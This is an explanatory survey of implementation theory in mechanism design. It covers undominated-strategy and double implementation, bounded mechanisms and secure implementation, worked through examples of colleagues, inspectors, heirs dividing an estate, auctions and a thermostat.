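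For three alternatives, Börgers solved this with a variant of approval voting, in which people vote for as many options as they like, but the method fails for four or more. He also proved a negative result, which Mukherjee, Muto and Ramaekers (2017) restate for bounded mechanisms in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies with Partially Honest Agents*. With only two agents or only three alternatives, no bounded mechanism implements an efficient rule that in some state accepts only compromises. The principal therefore can't guarantee that the colleagues will meet on Tuesday, although they may.

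The general case stayed open until Mukherjee, Muto and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation in undominated strategies by bounded mechanisms*, proved that a bounded mechanism can implement the whole Pareto correspondence. Sen, one of the four authors, explains the idea for strict rankings by adding "blue" and "green" messages to a modulo game. Blue messages give an agent his favourite outcome, and green ones give compromises. The outcomes are arranged so that green sometimes does strictly better than blue, so blue doesn't dominate green and an agent may reasonably send either. The hard part was to do this without ever producing an inefficient outcome.

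The 2019 theorem matters to a principal who wants to leave compromises possible. If she only wants efficiency, she can name a dictator, since with strict rankings a dictator's favourite outcome is always efficient. Carroll thinks the weaker goal of making every outcome acceptable is the more natural one for a principal who doesn't claim to know how agents choose among undominated messages. She can't count on them to reach any particular outcome on her list.

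### Long chains and large mechanisms

Strategy-resistance is necessary for implementation but not sufficient. Sen cites Ohseto's 1994 proof that the plurality correspondence, which allows any alternative that the most agents rank first, is strategy-resistant but can't always be implemented. The inspectors' example suggests that this is because strategy-resistance covers only a single change of type by one agent, while the contradiction in that example came from combining changes by two agents.

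Mukherjee, Muto and Ramaekers found a necessary and sufficient condition for agents who are *partially honest*. Such an agent lies if he gains by it, but prefers the more sincere of two messages that lead to the same outcome. With two agents, the condition concerns a table whose rows are labelled by any infinite sequence of agent 1's possible rankings, and whose columns are labelled by any such sequence for agent 2. For any outcome in the top left cell that F allows for the first pair of rankings, it must be possible to fill every other cell with an outcome F allows for that cell's pair, so that agent 1 never loses by moving down, judged by the lower row's ranking, and agent 2 never loses by moving right, judged by the ranking of the column further right. Strategy-resistance requires this only for the first step.

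Their mechanism follows the table. It starts as a modulo game, adds messages that dominate the ones with unwanted outcomes, then adds more messages to deal with the unwanted outcomes of the new ones, and continues without end. They prove that the mechanism is bounded if the agents are partially honest, even though the endless chain of messages resembles Jackson's trick. A finite version is enough for the Pareto correspondence. The result depends on agents caring how many lies they tell, since a message counts as more sincere if it contains fewer false rankings.

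Finite mechanisms may also need to be very large. The revelation principle lets a principal who relies on dominant strategies discard messages that no type uses. With undominated strategies she can't, because removing an unused message may make another message undominated. Carroll proved that no similar shortcut exists. For any number M, there is a problem with two agents, each with two possible types, that a finite mechanism can solve, but only with at least M messages for each agent.

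Carroll's construction replaces the endless chain with a circle. Each agent has messages numbered from 1 to 2M. For his first type, each even number dominates the odd number just below it. For his second type, each odd number dominates the even number just below it, and 1 dominates 2M. Neither type has a chain of more than one step, so the mechanism is bounded. But each message that one type keeps, the other type replaces with the next message round the circle. Carroll chose the preferences so that no short circle can work. This is a worst case, and he notes that auctions and other problems with more structure may still have simple answers.

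### Auctions and other applications

Some of those answers are now known. *Implementation in undominated strategies with applications to auction design, public good provision* (Mukherjee, Muto and Sen, 2024) gives a sufficient condition for finite mechanisms. The method starts from a strategy-proof function and adds outcomes that the principal likes better and the agents like less. Suppose one bidder values an object at 10, the other at 7, and the seller sets no minimum price. In the second-price auction, the first bidder pays 7. The new mechanism also allows the outcome in which he pays 10, and both outcomes can result from undominated messages. The seller never gets less than in the second-price auction and may get more.

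They say that the new mechanism "outperforms" the old one, meaning that every outcome is at least as good for the seller and some are better. This is a modest claim, because the theory gives no reason to expect that the bidder will ever send a message that costs him 10, only that no other message dominates it. The other two applications are similar. A government can fund a public project with outcomes that sometimes balance the budget, where the standard strategy-proof scheme runs a deficit. A matching office can allow every stable matching, where before it could allow only the one that suits the side with private preferences.

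Yamashita (2015), in *Implementation in Weakly Undominated Strategies, with Applications to Auctions and Bilateral Trade*, gives an upper bound on what a principal can guarantee when agents are assumed only to avoid weakly dominated strategies. According to Carroll, in some of Yamashita's examples she can guarantee more than dominant strategies allow, and in others she can't. The advantage is clearest when bidders are unsure of their own values. *Knightian Auctions* proves that in this case no dominant-strategy mechanism guarantees much more welfare than giving the object to a random bidder, while implementation in undominated strategies does guarantee a fraction of the maximum welfare.

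### Deleting messages more than once

In all these results, agents delete dominated messages only once. They could repeat this, deleting any messages that become dominated after earlier deletions. Börgers proved in 1995 that repetition doesn't help under *strict* dominance, where one message is better than another whatever the other agents send. Under mild conditions, a finite mechanism without lotteries implements only dictatorial functions, whether agents delete once or repeatedly. He left open whether lotteries would change this. *Börgers's Open Question Resolved* (Xiong, 2025) shows that with lotteries, one round still implements only dictatorial functions, but repeated deletion can implement others if there are at least three outcomes.

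Xiong's example fits the two colleagues exactly. Each names a day, and the table gives the chances of each day, with the first colleague choosing the row:

| | Tuesday | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tuesday** | Tuesday | ¼ Tuesday, ¾ Monday | ½ Tuesday, ½ Monday |
| **Monday** | ½ Tuesday, ½ Friday | Monday | ½ Monday, ½ Friday |
| **Friday** | ¼ Tuesday, ¾ Friday | ½ Monday, ½ Friday | Friday |

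The first colleague, who likes Monday best and Friday least, does better with "Tuesday" than with "Friday" in every column, so he drops "Friday". The second drops "Monday" for the same reason. Saying "Monday" would now give the first colleague a half chance of Friday, which he can avoid by saying "Tuesday". "Tuesday" is now better for him in both remaining columns, and likewise for the second colleague, so they meet on Tuesday. If the two share a ranking instead, they choose their common favourite under the same table.

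This mechanism has nine cells and no numbers race, and it picks a compromise with certainty. But the only states it covers are the six rankings the colleagues might share and this one disagreement. It also requires more of the colleagues. The first gives up "Monday" only because he is sure the second won't say it, and to be sure he has to know what the second wants and that the second drops dominated messages.

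## What can be achieved if agents avoid weakly dominated strategies in equilibrium?

The two colleagues could settle on Tuesday because each knew which days the other would drop. A principal who assumes equilibrium already assumes this kind of knowledge, since in equilibrium every agent correctly predicts what the others do. If she also assumes that no agent uses a weakly dominated strategy, she can achieve nearly any goal, including many that Maskin's theorem rules out under equilibrium alone.

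### An equilibrium that rests on a dominated message

Maskin monotonicity is necessary for Nash implementation because an equilibrium remains an equilibrium after any change of state that does not lower its outcome in any agent's ranking. But Maskin and Sjostrom point out that the same change can make one of the equilibrium messages weakly dominated. The equilibrium then still exists, even if its outcome is no longer desired, but agents who avoid weakly dominated messages will not play it.

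Maskin's energy authority is a case in point. It wanted oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2, and no mechanism could achieve this in Nash equilibrium. Alice always likes oil better than coal or nuclear power, but she ranks coal above nuclear power in state 1 and below it in state 2. Suppose Bob always likes nuclear power best, then oil, then coal. Chung and Ely (2002), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, give a mechanism for rankings with exactly this pattern, which they take from Jackson and Srivastava. Bob chooses the row and Alice the column:

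| | Alice: "coal" | Alice: "nuclear" |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob: "oil"** | oil | oil |
| **Bob: "Alice decides"** | coal | nuclear |

In state 1, Alice would choose coal if Bob let her decide. He prefers oil to coal, so he says "oil", and oil is the only equilibrium outcome. In state 2, she would choose nuclear power, which is what he wants, so he lets her decide.

State 2 has a second Nash equilibrium, in which Bob says "oil" because he expects Alice to say "coal". Alice has no reason to change her message, since Bob's choice makes it irrelevant. But "coal" is weakly dominated for her in state 2, because it gives the same outcome as "nuclear" if Bob says "oil" and a worse one if he lets her decide. The only undominated Nash equilibrium gives nuclear power. This result requires Alice to be certain that she prefers nuclear power to coal. Chung and Ely show that even a slight doubt can bring the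 bad equilibrium back.

Excluding equilibria can also do harm, because a desired outcome may depend on a dominated message. Maskin and Sjostrom mention a rule that can be implemented in Nash equilibrium but not under a closely related refinement, though they think refinements help more often than they hurt.

### Which rules become possible

Palfrey and Srivastava (1991) showed in *Nash Implementation Using Undominated Strategies* that if agents avoid weakly dominated strategies in equilibrium, a principal can implement any rule that satisfies no veto power. The result holds for three or more agents, provided that none is ever indifferent among all the outcomes. Plurality voting is one such rule, although it isn't monotonic.

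The exact condition, which Maskin and Sjostrom call property Q, replaces monotonicity. If the principal wants some outcome in state θ but not in state θ′, property Q requires that some agent rank a pair of outcomes differently in the two states and not be indifferent among all outcomes in θ′. Monotonicity also requires someone's ranking to change, but the change must involve the outcome the principal no longer wants, while under property Q it can involve any two outcomes. In the plurality example, the two voters who moved B above C provide the required change, although nobody changed his mind about A.

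A principal needs property Q. If it fails, every agent either has the same ranking in both states or is indifferent among all outcomes in θ′. An agent with the same ranking has the same best replies and the same dominated messages in both states. For an agent who is indifferent among all outcomes, every message is a best reply and none is dominated. So every undominated equilibrium in θ is also one in θ′, and the principal must want its outcome in θ′ too.

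This still leaves out some important cases. If three engineers care only about their fees, they rank the outcomes the same way whether the bridge is sound or faulty. No mechanism of this kind can then get the truth out of them, because that requires at least one of them to rank the outcomes differently when the bridge is faulty.

Palfrey and Srivastava had already found in 1989 that the same assumption removes the multiple equilibrium problem when agents have private information, provided that each agent's preferences depend only on that agent's own information. The result covers the three voters who each preferred B with probability q, because an A-supporter who votes for B in an ordinary majority vote is using a dominated strategy.

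### Why the general mechanism needs endless numbers

The general mechanism has to make a false statement about one's own preferences dominated. Maskin and Sjostrom give a version that can be tried out on the three inspectors. Each inspector names an outcome and a state, as in Maskin's mechanism. He then states his own ranking a second time, separately, and names three whole numbers, which we can call his draw number, his bid and his bar. The principal applies two rules:

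1. **Agreement.** If all the inspectors, or all but one, make the same consistent report, she carries out the outcome they named.
2. **The draw.** Otherwise she adds up the draw numbers and divides by six. A remainder of 1, 2 or 3 means that the inspector with that number gets the outcome he named. A remainder of 4, 5 or 0 means that inspector 1, 2 or 3 respectively gets whichever he prefers of the outcomes his two colleagues named. To decide which he prefers, she uses his separate ranking if his bid is higher than a colleague's bar, and otherwise the ranking implied by the state he reported.

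Under the first rule, the principal ignores a lone dissenter, just as she did with the engineers. If the system is faulty and all three inspectors report "sound, deploy", none of them can change the outcome alone, so the joint lie is a Nash equilibrium.

Inspector 1's separate ranking is used only in the draw, where being truthful can only help him, so he states it truthfully. But reporting "sound" implies that he prefers deployment to a retest, when he actually prefers the retest. Suppose the remainder is 4 and his colleagues have named those two outcomes. He gets the retest if his bid is above the bar and deployment if it isn't. A bid of 9 is therefore at least as good as a bid of 8, and better if the bar is 8. A bid of 10 dominates a bid of 9 in the same way, and so on, so every message in which he reports "sound" is dominated. If he reports "faulty", his two rankings agree, so his bid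 makes no difference and no higher bid dominates a lower one.

Inspector 2 is in the same position, because his ranking also depends on the state. So both must report "faulty" in an undominated equilibrium. As long as nobody randomises, the draw rules out disagreements just as the modulo game did, so holding the system back is the only equilibrium outcome left.

The weakness is that only other lies dominate inspector 1's lie. An honest report doesn't dominate it, because honesty might break up an agreement he likes. If one colleague says "sound, deploy" and the other asks for a contract for inspector 2, inspector 1 can secure deployment by joining the lie. If he is honest, the draw might give the contract to inspector 2, which is inspector 1's worst outcome. So the mechanism isn't bounded in Jackson's sense, and like his table it works only because the chain of dominating lies is endless.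 With a maximum bid of 1,000, the lie with a bid of 1,000 would be undominated, and the joint lie would again be an equilibrium in undominated strategies.

### What a bounded mechanism has to do

*Undominated Nash Implementation in Bounded Mechanisms* (Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava, 1994) gives necessary conditions and sufficient conditions for implementation when the principal can't use endless chains. Almost all economic settings satisfy these conditions, as do several interesting voting rules. By contrast, Jackson found that very little can be implemented with bounded mechanisms when agents avoid dominated strategies but need not play an equilibrium.

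Part of the reason follows from the definitions. Suppose all rankings are strict and some agent sends a dominated message in an unwanted equilibrium. If the mechanism is bounded, he has an undominated message that dominates it. Switching to that message leaves him no worse off, and he can't do better because he was in equilibrium, so the outcome stays the same. The other agents with dominated messages can then switch in turn. If no switch gave anyone a reason to deviate, the process would end in an undominated equilibrium with the same unwanted outcome. So some switch must give someone a reason to deviate.

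The energy mechanism has this property. When Alice switches from "coal" to "nuclear", the outcome is still oil, but Bob can now gain by letting her decide. The inspectors' bids don't have it, since the joint lie is as stable with a bid of 9 as with a bid of 8. The argument also shows that, with a bounded mechanism, a principal who wants an outcome in one state can't exclude it in another state where everyone ranks it first.

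### Two heirs

Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava found a much simpler mechanism for economic settings. It works even with only two agents, and it can implement any social choice function that depends only on the agents' rankings and never leaves anyone with nothing. The principal must be able to withhold goods, and each agent must care only about his own share and always want more.

Suppose Clara and David are to inherit 12 hectares of land and 120,000 in cash. Each either prefers land, valuing a hectare at 20,000, or prefers cash, valuing a hectare at 5,000. They know each other's tastes, but the executor doesn't. The executor wants the land to go mainly to someone who cares about it, so if only one heir prefers land, that heir should get two-thirds of both the land and the cash. If their tastes are the same, each should get half of both.

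The executor asks each heir to describe both heirs' tastes. An heir gets nothing if his description of the other heir's tastes differs from her own description of them. Otherwise each gets the share that the other's report implies. Instead of describing tastes, an heir may name two bundles of land and cash. He then gets nothing. If the other heir has described tastes, she gets whichever of the two bundles suits the taste she claimed for herself. If both heirs name bundles, neither gets anything.

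An heir who names bundles always gets nothing, so naming bundles is dominated. Misdescribing your own tastes is also dominated. When both heirs describe tastes, what Clara says about herself doesn't affect her own share, though it can make David lose his. It affects her share only if David names bundles, and then a false description can give her the wrong bundle. The honest version of her message dominates the false one directly, so there is no endless chain of messages each dominated by the next. Once both heirs describe themselves truthfully, each must also describe the other truthfully to get anything, so full honesty is the only undominated equilibrium. Deleting dominated messages in rounds gives the same result and leaves each heir with only one message, so there is no equilibrium in which they randomise.

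Still, the mechanism gives agents a peculiar reason to be honest. Suppose both heirs prefer cash, so each should get half. If Clara claims to prefer land and David confirms it, she gets two-thirds and he gets a third. This is a Nash equilibrium, because David would get nothing if he contradicted her. Clara's only reason not to lie is that she might receive the wrong bundle if David contradicted her anyway. Maskin and Sjostrom call this the mechanism's "most disturbing feature".

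### Three heirs

*Implementation in Undominated Nash Equilibria without Integer Games* (Sjostrom, 1994) avoids this problem if there are at least three agents. Each agent reports his own preference ranking and those of two neighbours. According to Maskin and Sjostrom, the only dominated messages are those in which an agent misreports his own ranking. Once these are removed, strict dominance leads each agent to report the same rankings for his neighbours as they report for themselves.

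A small mechanism with these properties can divide the estate if Clara and David have a sister, Emma. If exactly one of the three prefers land, the executor wants that heir to get half of everything and the other two a quarter each. Otherwise each is to get a third. All three describe everyone's tastes, and Clara's share then depends on how the descriptions fit together:

1. If she describes David or Emma differently from how they describe themselves, she gets nothing.
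2. If she matches them both, and they agree about her, she gets the share the executor's rule gives her, based on their description of her and their descriptions of themselves.
3. If she matches them both, but they disagree about her, she gets a small bundle chosen by her own description. This is 2 hectares and 10,000 if she claims to prefer land, or 1 hectare and 20,000 if she claims to prefer cash.

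The same rules apply to David and Emma. Both bundles are smaller than any share under the executor's rule, so the estate can always cover them.

Suppose all three prefer cash. What Clara says about herself affects her own share only under rule 3. If David and Emma disagree about her, she gets a bundle worth 20,000 to her if she claims to prefer land, and one worth 25,000 if she tells the truth. Otherwise the claim makes no difference to her. So any message in which she describes herself falsely is weakly dominated by the same message with a true description. The same holds for David and Emma.

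Neither a true nor a false description of the other two heirs is dominated for Clara at this stage. David, for example, could say anything about himself, so either description of him might match his own. But if Clara realises that David and Emma will describe themselves truthfully, she knows she will get something if she describes both truthfully and nothing if she describes either falsely. So she describes them truthfully as well, and each heir gets 4 hectares and 40,000.

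Clara's reason for honesty is now easier to believe. That reason applies if David and Emma have different ideas of what she will say about herself, and either of them could be wrong about that without doing anything foolish. Doubt also helps the executor, because even the slightest chance that they disagree gives Clara a reason to tell the truth. In Maskin's mechanism, a slight doubt about a colleague gave an inspector a reason to start a race.

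Both estate mechanisms rely on the executor's threat to withhold property, which the heirs might persuade her to abandon afterwards. Sjostrom's follow-up, *Undominated Nash Implementation with Collusion and Renegotiation*, shows that any efficient social choice function can be implemented with three or more agents, even if they can collude and renegotiate bad outcomes. The mechanism is again bounded and uses no integer or modulo game. The result requires a weak condition on how renegotiation works, and the agents must still avoid dominated strategies.

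### How much does honesty pay?

The joint lie is still possible with three heirs. If Clara claims to prefer land, and David and Emma confirm it, she gets half the estate, worth 90,000 to her, instead of a third, worth 60,000. David and Emma can't contradict her without losing their shares. To prevent the lie, the executor relies entirely on Clara's reluctance to send a message that would leave her worse off if her siblings disagreed about her.

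That reluctance may be very slight. If Clara thinks there is a 1% chance that they will disagree, honesty earns her an extra 50 on average (1% of 5,000). If she is sure they will agree, it earns her nothing extra. But she would gain 30,000 if they expected her to lie and went along with it. She can't make this happen by lying, since they all report at the same time, so she has a strong incentive to let them think she will lie.

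David's decision then depends on whether he trusts Clara to act on an incentive of 50 or less. Describing her as preferring cash gets him a third of the estate, worth 60,000 to him, if she is honest and nothing if she lies. Describing her as preferring land gets him a quarter, worth 45,000, if she lies and nothing if she is honest. He therefore does better to confirm the lie that she prefers land if he thinks she has less than a 3/7 chance (about 43%) of being honest.

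The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that Clara cares only about her own share. If David and Emma have already decided to say that she prefers land, her honesty would leave them with nothing, a loss of 90,000 between them. If she cared about their money even a thousandth as much as her own, that loss would outweigh the 50 she gains by telling the truth.

People might learn to avoid dominated messages with practice, but they will learn very little if those messages hardly ever lower their payoffs. Cabrales and Ponti (2000), in *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics*, studied this problem mathematically for Sjostrom's 1994 mechanism. The mechanism has other Nash equilibria, whose payoffs can be very different from the ones the planner wants. If strategies with higher payoffs spread faster than those with lower payoffs, the population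 can end up in one of these equilibria. In the estate example, lying would stop declining if the siblings' disagreements disappeared before the lying did, because liars would then do as well as everyone else.

The outcome is better if people always switch to a best reply to what the others are doing. Cabrales and Ponti prove that this process leads to the equilibrium the planner wants, as long as every strategy is in use at the start. People who learn this way respond to an advantage of 50 as readily as to one of 30,000. Maskin and Sjostrom are wary of such models because a fully rational agent would try to exploit others who adjusted so naively.

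## How can one mechanism work under two theories of behaviour?

The mechanism for the three heirs keeps Clara honest only if she avoids weakly dominated messages, and the executor can't tell in advance whether she will. Double implementation requires the Nash equilibrium outcomes N(θ) and the undominated Nash equilibrium outcomes U(θ) to both equal the wanted outcomes F(θ) in every state θ. The agents still have to reach an equilibrium, but the principal gets a wanted outcome whether or not they avoid weakly dominated messages.

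In *Secure implementation*, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) trace double implementation to an unpublished 1979 paper by Maskin. Maskin paired Nash equilibrium with *strong* Nash equilibrium, in which no group of agents can all gain by changing their strategies together. Later work by Jackson, Yamato and Tatamitani paired Nash equilibrium with undominated Nash equilibrium.

### A mechanism that fails the other way

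A mechanism that works in Nash equilibrium can also fail if the agents do avoid dominated messages. Suppose a city wants to buy a generator at cost from one of two suppliers. Both suppliers know that it costs 100 to make, but the city doesn't. The city invites sealed bids of any amount up to 200, buys from the lower bidder at the price bid, and tosses a coin if the bids are equal.

The only Nash equilibrium is for both suppliers to bid 100. If the winning bid were higher, someone could gain by undercutting it; if it were lower, the winner would lose money; and if only one supplier bid 100, he could ask for slightly more and still win. The city therefore gets what it wants. But a bid of 100 never earns a supplier anything, while a bid of 110 never loses him anything and earns 10 if his rival asks for more. Bidding 100 is therefore weakly dominated, so U(θ) is empty and the city can't predict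 what suppliers who avoid such bids will do.

For a social choice function, this kind of failure can occur only if the set of messages is infinite. Every finite game has an equilibrium, possibly with randomising, in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. So if every Nash equilibrium of a finite mechanism, including those with randomising, gives the one wanted outcome, some undominated equilibrium gives it too. This argument doesn't cover mechanisms with integer games, because their message sets are infinite. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that in Maskin's canonical mechanism, naming the wanted outcome may be weakly dominated for an agent who likes that outcome least.

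### When no message is weakly dominated

The two theories agree if no agent has a weakly dominated message in any state. Every Nash equilibrium is then undominated, so N(θ) = U(θ). If the mechanism also implements F in Nash equilibrium, both sets equal F(θ), so it doubly implements F. The mechanism is also bounded, because Jackson's condition restricts only dominated messages.

This is more than the principal needs. It is enough for the messages used in equilibrium to be undominated, and one way to ensure that is to make honesty the *only* best reply to honesty. If every other message would leave Clara worse off when her siblings are honest, then no other message does at least as well as honesty in every case, so honesty is undominated.

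Double implementation requires F to be Maskin monotonic, because a mechanism that doubly implements F also implements it in Nash equilibrium, and no mechanism can do that unless F is monotonic. This rules out plurality voting and the energy authority's choice between oil and nuclear power, both of which became implementable when agents avoided dominated strategies in equilibrium.

With three or more agents, any rule that can be implemented in Nash equilibrium can also be doubly implemented. Yamato (1993), in *Double implementation in Nash and undominated Nash equilibria*, proved that monotonicity is necessary and sufficient for double implementation in a large class of economic environments. Yamato (1999), in *Nash implementation and double implementation*, proved the general result, which also covers non-economic settings, by modifying the canonical mechanism so that all its Nash equilibria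 are undominated. The 1999 paper gives a separate characterisation for two agents.

The rule doesn't need to be monotonic if some of the principal's agents are partially honest. Such an agent abandons a joint lie once his own report makes no difference to the outcome, which eliminates some equilibria that would otherwise survive. Hagiwara (2019), in *Double implementation without no-veto-power*, proved that with at least three agents, two of them partially honest, a rule can be doubly implemented if it allows every outcome that everyone ranks first. Plurality voting meets this condition. With only one partially honest agent, the same condition is sufficient when combined with a weak form of no veto power.

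### Letting the heirs correct each other

The executor's rule for dividing the estate is monotonic, so she doesn't have to rely on Clara's caution. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a mechanism without a number race for two agents dividing goods. The version below adapts it to Clara and David, with the same estate and division rule as when they were the only two heirs. A hectare is again worth 20,000 to an heir who prefers land and 5,000 to one who prefers cash.

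Each heir describes both heirs' tastes and proposes a division that gives the other at least a tenth of the land and the cash.

1. If the two messages are identical, and the division is the one the executor's rule prescribes for those tastes, she carries it out.
2. If they agree about David's taste but not about Clara's, David gets nothing. Clara gets the share she proposed for herself, provided that it would be worth at least 5,000 less than the share David proposed for her, judged by the taste he ascribed to her. Otherwise she gets nothing either. The same rule applies with the names exchanged.
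3. In all other cases, neither gets anything.

Suppose both heirs prefer cash, but both report that Clara prefers land and should therefore get two-thirds of everything, or 8 hectares and 80,000. That share is worth 120,000 to her, well above the 90,000 she is due. In the earlier mechanisms, this lie was a Nash equilibrium. Here Clara can say that she prefers cash and ask for 7 hectares and 95,000 instead. The executor grants this request because someone who preferred land would value the new share at 235,000, less than the 240,000 for the original. The new share is worth 130,000 to Clara, so she gains by correcting the lie, and the lie is no longer an equilibrium.

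The same method works for any heir whose taste is misreported in the joint report. A misreported cash-lover can give up a hectare for 15,000, and a misreported land-lover can buy one for 10,000. The heir gains 10,000 from either exchange, while someone with the reported taste would lose 5,000.

If the heirs send conflicting messages, at least one of them gets nothing. That heir could get something by agreeing about the other's taste, disagreeing about his or her own, and asking for 5,000 less than the other has offered. The same deviation works if they send identical messages with the wrong division. So honest agreement is the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

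Honesty is also undominated, because it is Clara's only best reply when David is honest. Any other message then gives her either nothing or a share worth less to her, and she loses at least 5,000 either way. In the mechanism with three heirs, by contrast, lying cost her 5,000 only if her siblings disagreed about her.

### An integer game without endless chains

This mechanism works because the executor can trade land against cash and withhold both. In voting and many other group decisions, there is nothing similar to trade or withhold. Tatamitani's *Double Implementation in Nash and Undominated Nash Equilibria in Social Choice Environments* (1993) addresses such settings. It proves that with three or more agents, one mechanism can doubly implement a rule that satisfies monotonicity and no veto power if there is also a punishment outcome, which the paper calls a "holocaust". The mechanism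 is bounded even though it contains an integer game.

That is surprising, because in the three inspectors' race, asking for contract e with the number 9 dominated asking for it with 8, asking with 10 dominated asking with 9, and so on without end. A small addition to their mechanism shows how a punishment can stop this sequence. The addition is inspired by Tatamitani's theorem but not taken from his paper.

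Suppose the principal can close the programme and pay nobody, which all three inspectors like least in both states. Besides the usual reports, an inspector may now send a *test* with a number attached. A test names one colleague and one exact message, such as "inspector 1 asks for e with the number 8". The principal ignores the test if the other two inspectors agree on a consistent report, and otherwise acts on it only if its sender wins the race. When she acts on it, she orders a retest if the colleague sent exactly that message and closes the programme if he sent anything else.

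For inspector 1, naming 9 no longer dominates naming 8. Suppose inspector 2 tests for the 8 and attaches the number 10, while inspector 3 sends an inconsistent report with the number 1. Inspector 2 wins the race whether inspector 1 names 8 or 9, but inspector 1 gets a retest if he named 8 and loses everything if he named 9. Naming 8 doesn't dominate naming 9 either, because inspector 2 might have tested for the 9 instead.

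The argument applies to any two messages, including honest reports and tests, because a colleague can always test for one of them with a number higher than the number in either. Each of the two is therefore the better choice against something colleagues might send, so no message is weakly dominated in either state.

The equilibria don't change. A lone inspector can't upset an honest consensus with a test, and joint lies fail for the same reason as before. In a race, each inspector could still get his favourite outcome by naming a higher number, and no two share a favourite. So if nobody randomises, the only equilibria are the honest ones. Since no message is dominated, the mechanism doubly implements the principal's rule and is bounded.

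In this example, the inspectors don't need a common punishment. The threat in a test aimed at inspector 1 could be the contract for inspector 2, which inspector 1 ranks last in both states, and the threat in a test aimed at inspector 2 could be the contract for inspector 1. This fits Yamato's 1999 result, which, as Maskin and Sjostrom report it, doesn't require a punishment outcome.

The construction also shows that boundedness guarantees little. Jackson meant the condition to exclude endless chains, and this mechanism has none, but its race still has no highest number, and a cap would bring back a bad equilibrium. Inspectors also have no obvious reason to send a test, since anyone who wins the race with one could have had his favourite outcome instead. The tests keep other messages undominated only because dominance takes into account every message a colleague could send, however unlikely.

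### Prices and quantities instead of a race

Markets allow a more natural solution. In a competitive equilibrium, also called a Walras equilibrium, every trader takes prices as given, and the total amount people want to buy equals the total amount others want to sell. Maskin and Sjostrom describe simple mechanisms by Hurwicz and Schmeidler in which traders propose prices and quantities, and the Nash equilibria give exactly these outcomes. But out of equilibrium, those mechanisms could assign traders more goods than existed.

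Giraud and Stahn (2013), in *Nash-implementation of competitive equilibria via a bounded mechanism*, construct a price-quantity mechanism that never allocates more goods than are available. It fully implements competitive equilibria in Nash equilibrium, and no pure strategy (one without randomising) is weakly dominated. The mechanism is therefore bounded and, by the argument above, also doubly implements the competitive outcomes. It uses no integer game, and the traders' preferences don't have to be continuous or even form a consistent ranking.

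Trading games can have an equilibrium in which nobody trades, because there is no point in making an offer if nobody else does. Giraud and Stahn mention an earlier game by Weyers in which this equilibrium disappears only after two rounds of deleting weakly dominated strategies. Their own mechanism has to rule out no trade as a Nash equilibrium outcome, unless no trade happens to be a competitive outcome.

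The result requires at least three traders and a condition that keeps equilibria away from the edges of what is feasible. Without such a condition, the competitive rule isn't monotonic. As Maskin and Sjostrom explain, if a trader holds all there is of some good, whether the prices are in equilibrium can depend on whether he wants more of it than exists. A change in that preference can remove the equilibrium without changing how he ranks any feasible outcome.

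### Dominant strategies and Nash equilibrium together

Saijo and colleagues study a more demanding pair of theories. They call a mechanism *secure* if, in every state, the agents have dominant strategies that give the desired outcome, and every Nash equilibrium gives that outcome too. An agent who knows nothing about the others can then play his dominant strategy, and agents who know a great deal about each other can't settle on an equilibrium with a different outcome.

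The second-price auction meets only half of this definition. Suppose Ann values an object at 10 and Ben values it at 5. Bidding their own value is best for each of them whatever the other bids, so Ann should win and pay 5. But suppose Ann bids 0 and Ben bids 20. Ben wins, pays nothing and gains 5. To win, Ann would have to bid more than 20 and pay 20 for something worth 10 to her. Neither can gain by bidding differently, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the object goes to Ben, who values it less.

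Ben wins in many other equilibria too, since any bid of at most 5 by Ann forms an equilibrium with any bid of at least 10 by Ben. In equilibria where Ann wins, the price can be anything from 0 to 10. Both bids in the example are weakly dominated, so the auction works in undominated Nash equilibrium but not in Nash equilibrium.

Saijo and colleagues prove that a social choice function f can be securely implemented if and only if it satisfies two conditions. One is strategy-proofness, and the other is the *rectangular property*. Let θ be the true state, θ′ a false one, and θ′₋ᵢ the part of θ′ that the agents other than i report. With uᵢ as agent i's true utility, the property requires that

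if uᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ′₋ᵢ)) = uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ′₋ᵢ)) for every agent i, then f(θ′) = f(θ).

If the agents falsely report θ′, and no agent would gain or lose by being the only one to switch to the truth, their reports must produce the same outcome as the truth would.

If the two conditions hold, it is enough to ask each agent to report his own preferences. At any Nash equilibrium θ′, no agent can gain by switching to the truth, and none can lose by it, because strategy-proofness makes the truth a dominant strategy. Each agent is therefore indifferent between his report and the truth, so by the rectangular property the outcome is f(θ), where θ is the agents' true preferences.

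The property is also necessary. If each agent is indifferent between his false report and the truth, his false report is also a best reply, because telling the truth is a dominant strategy. The false reports then form a Nash equilibrium, where a secure mechanism must give the wanted outcome.

The auction violates the property. When Ann bids 0 and Ben bids 20, Ben wins and pays nothing. Ann would still lose if she alone switched to her true value of 10, and Ben would still win and pay nothing if he alone switched to his true value of 5. Each is therefore indifferent to switching, but if both switched, Ann would win.

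Security brings several advantages that the other mechanisms lack:

- The principal can use a direct mechanism without losing anything, because asking for preferences works whenever any secure mechanism does.
- Agents may randomise, or even coordinate their randomising through a shared signal, without producing an unwanted outcome.
- If the agents have private information, the mechanism still works whatever they believe about each other. In every Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the outcome is the wanted one in all states that the agents consider possible.

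### How few rules are secure

The positive cases involve money and a decision that can vary continuously. Suppose two flatmates, whose ideal temperatures are 18 and 22 degrees, must set a thermostat. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the temperature and his ideal. The landlord sets the average of the two ideals they report, and charges each flatmate the other's reported loss. If the second flatmate reports b, the first's total cost at temperature y is (y − 18)² + (y − b)². This is lowest halfway between 18 and b, which he gets only by reporting 18. The truth is therefore his only best reply to any report by the other. The same is true of the second flatmate, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to report truthfully.

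The result fails if the thermostat is replaced with a yes-or-no decision. Suppose two neighbours would each gain 10 from a fence, after its cost. They report their gains, and the fence is built if the total is positive. A neighbour whose report changes the decision pays for the harm this does to the other, as measured by the other's report. If both report −30, neither can change the decision by switching to the truth, because 10 − 30 is negative. One of them could get the fence built by reporting 31, but he would then pay 30 for a gain of 10. Both reporting −30 is therefore an equilibrium, and the fence is not built even though both would benefit from it. Saijo and colleagues prove that if the agents' gains can be any number, no secure mechanism always makes the yes-or-no decision with the higher total value.

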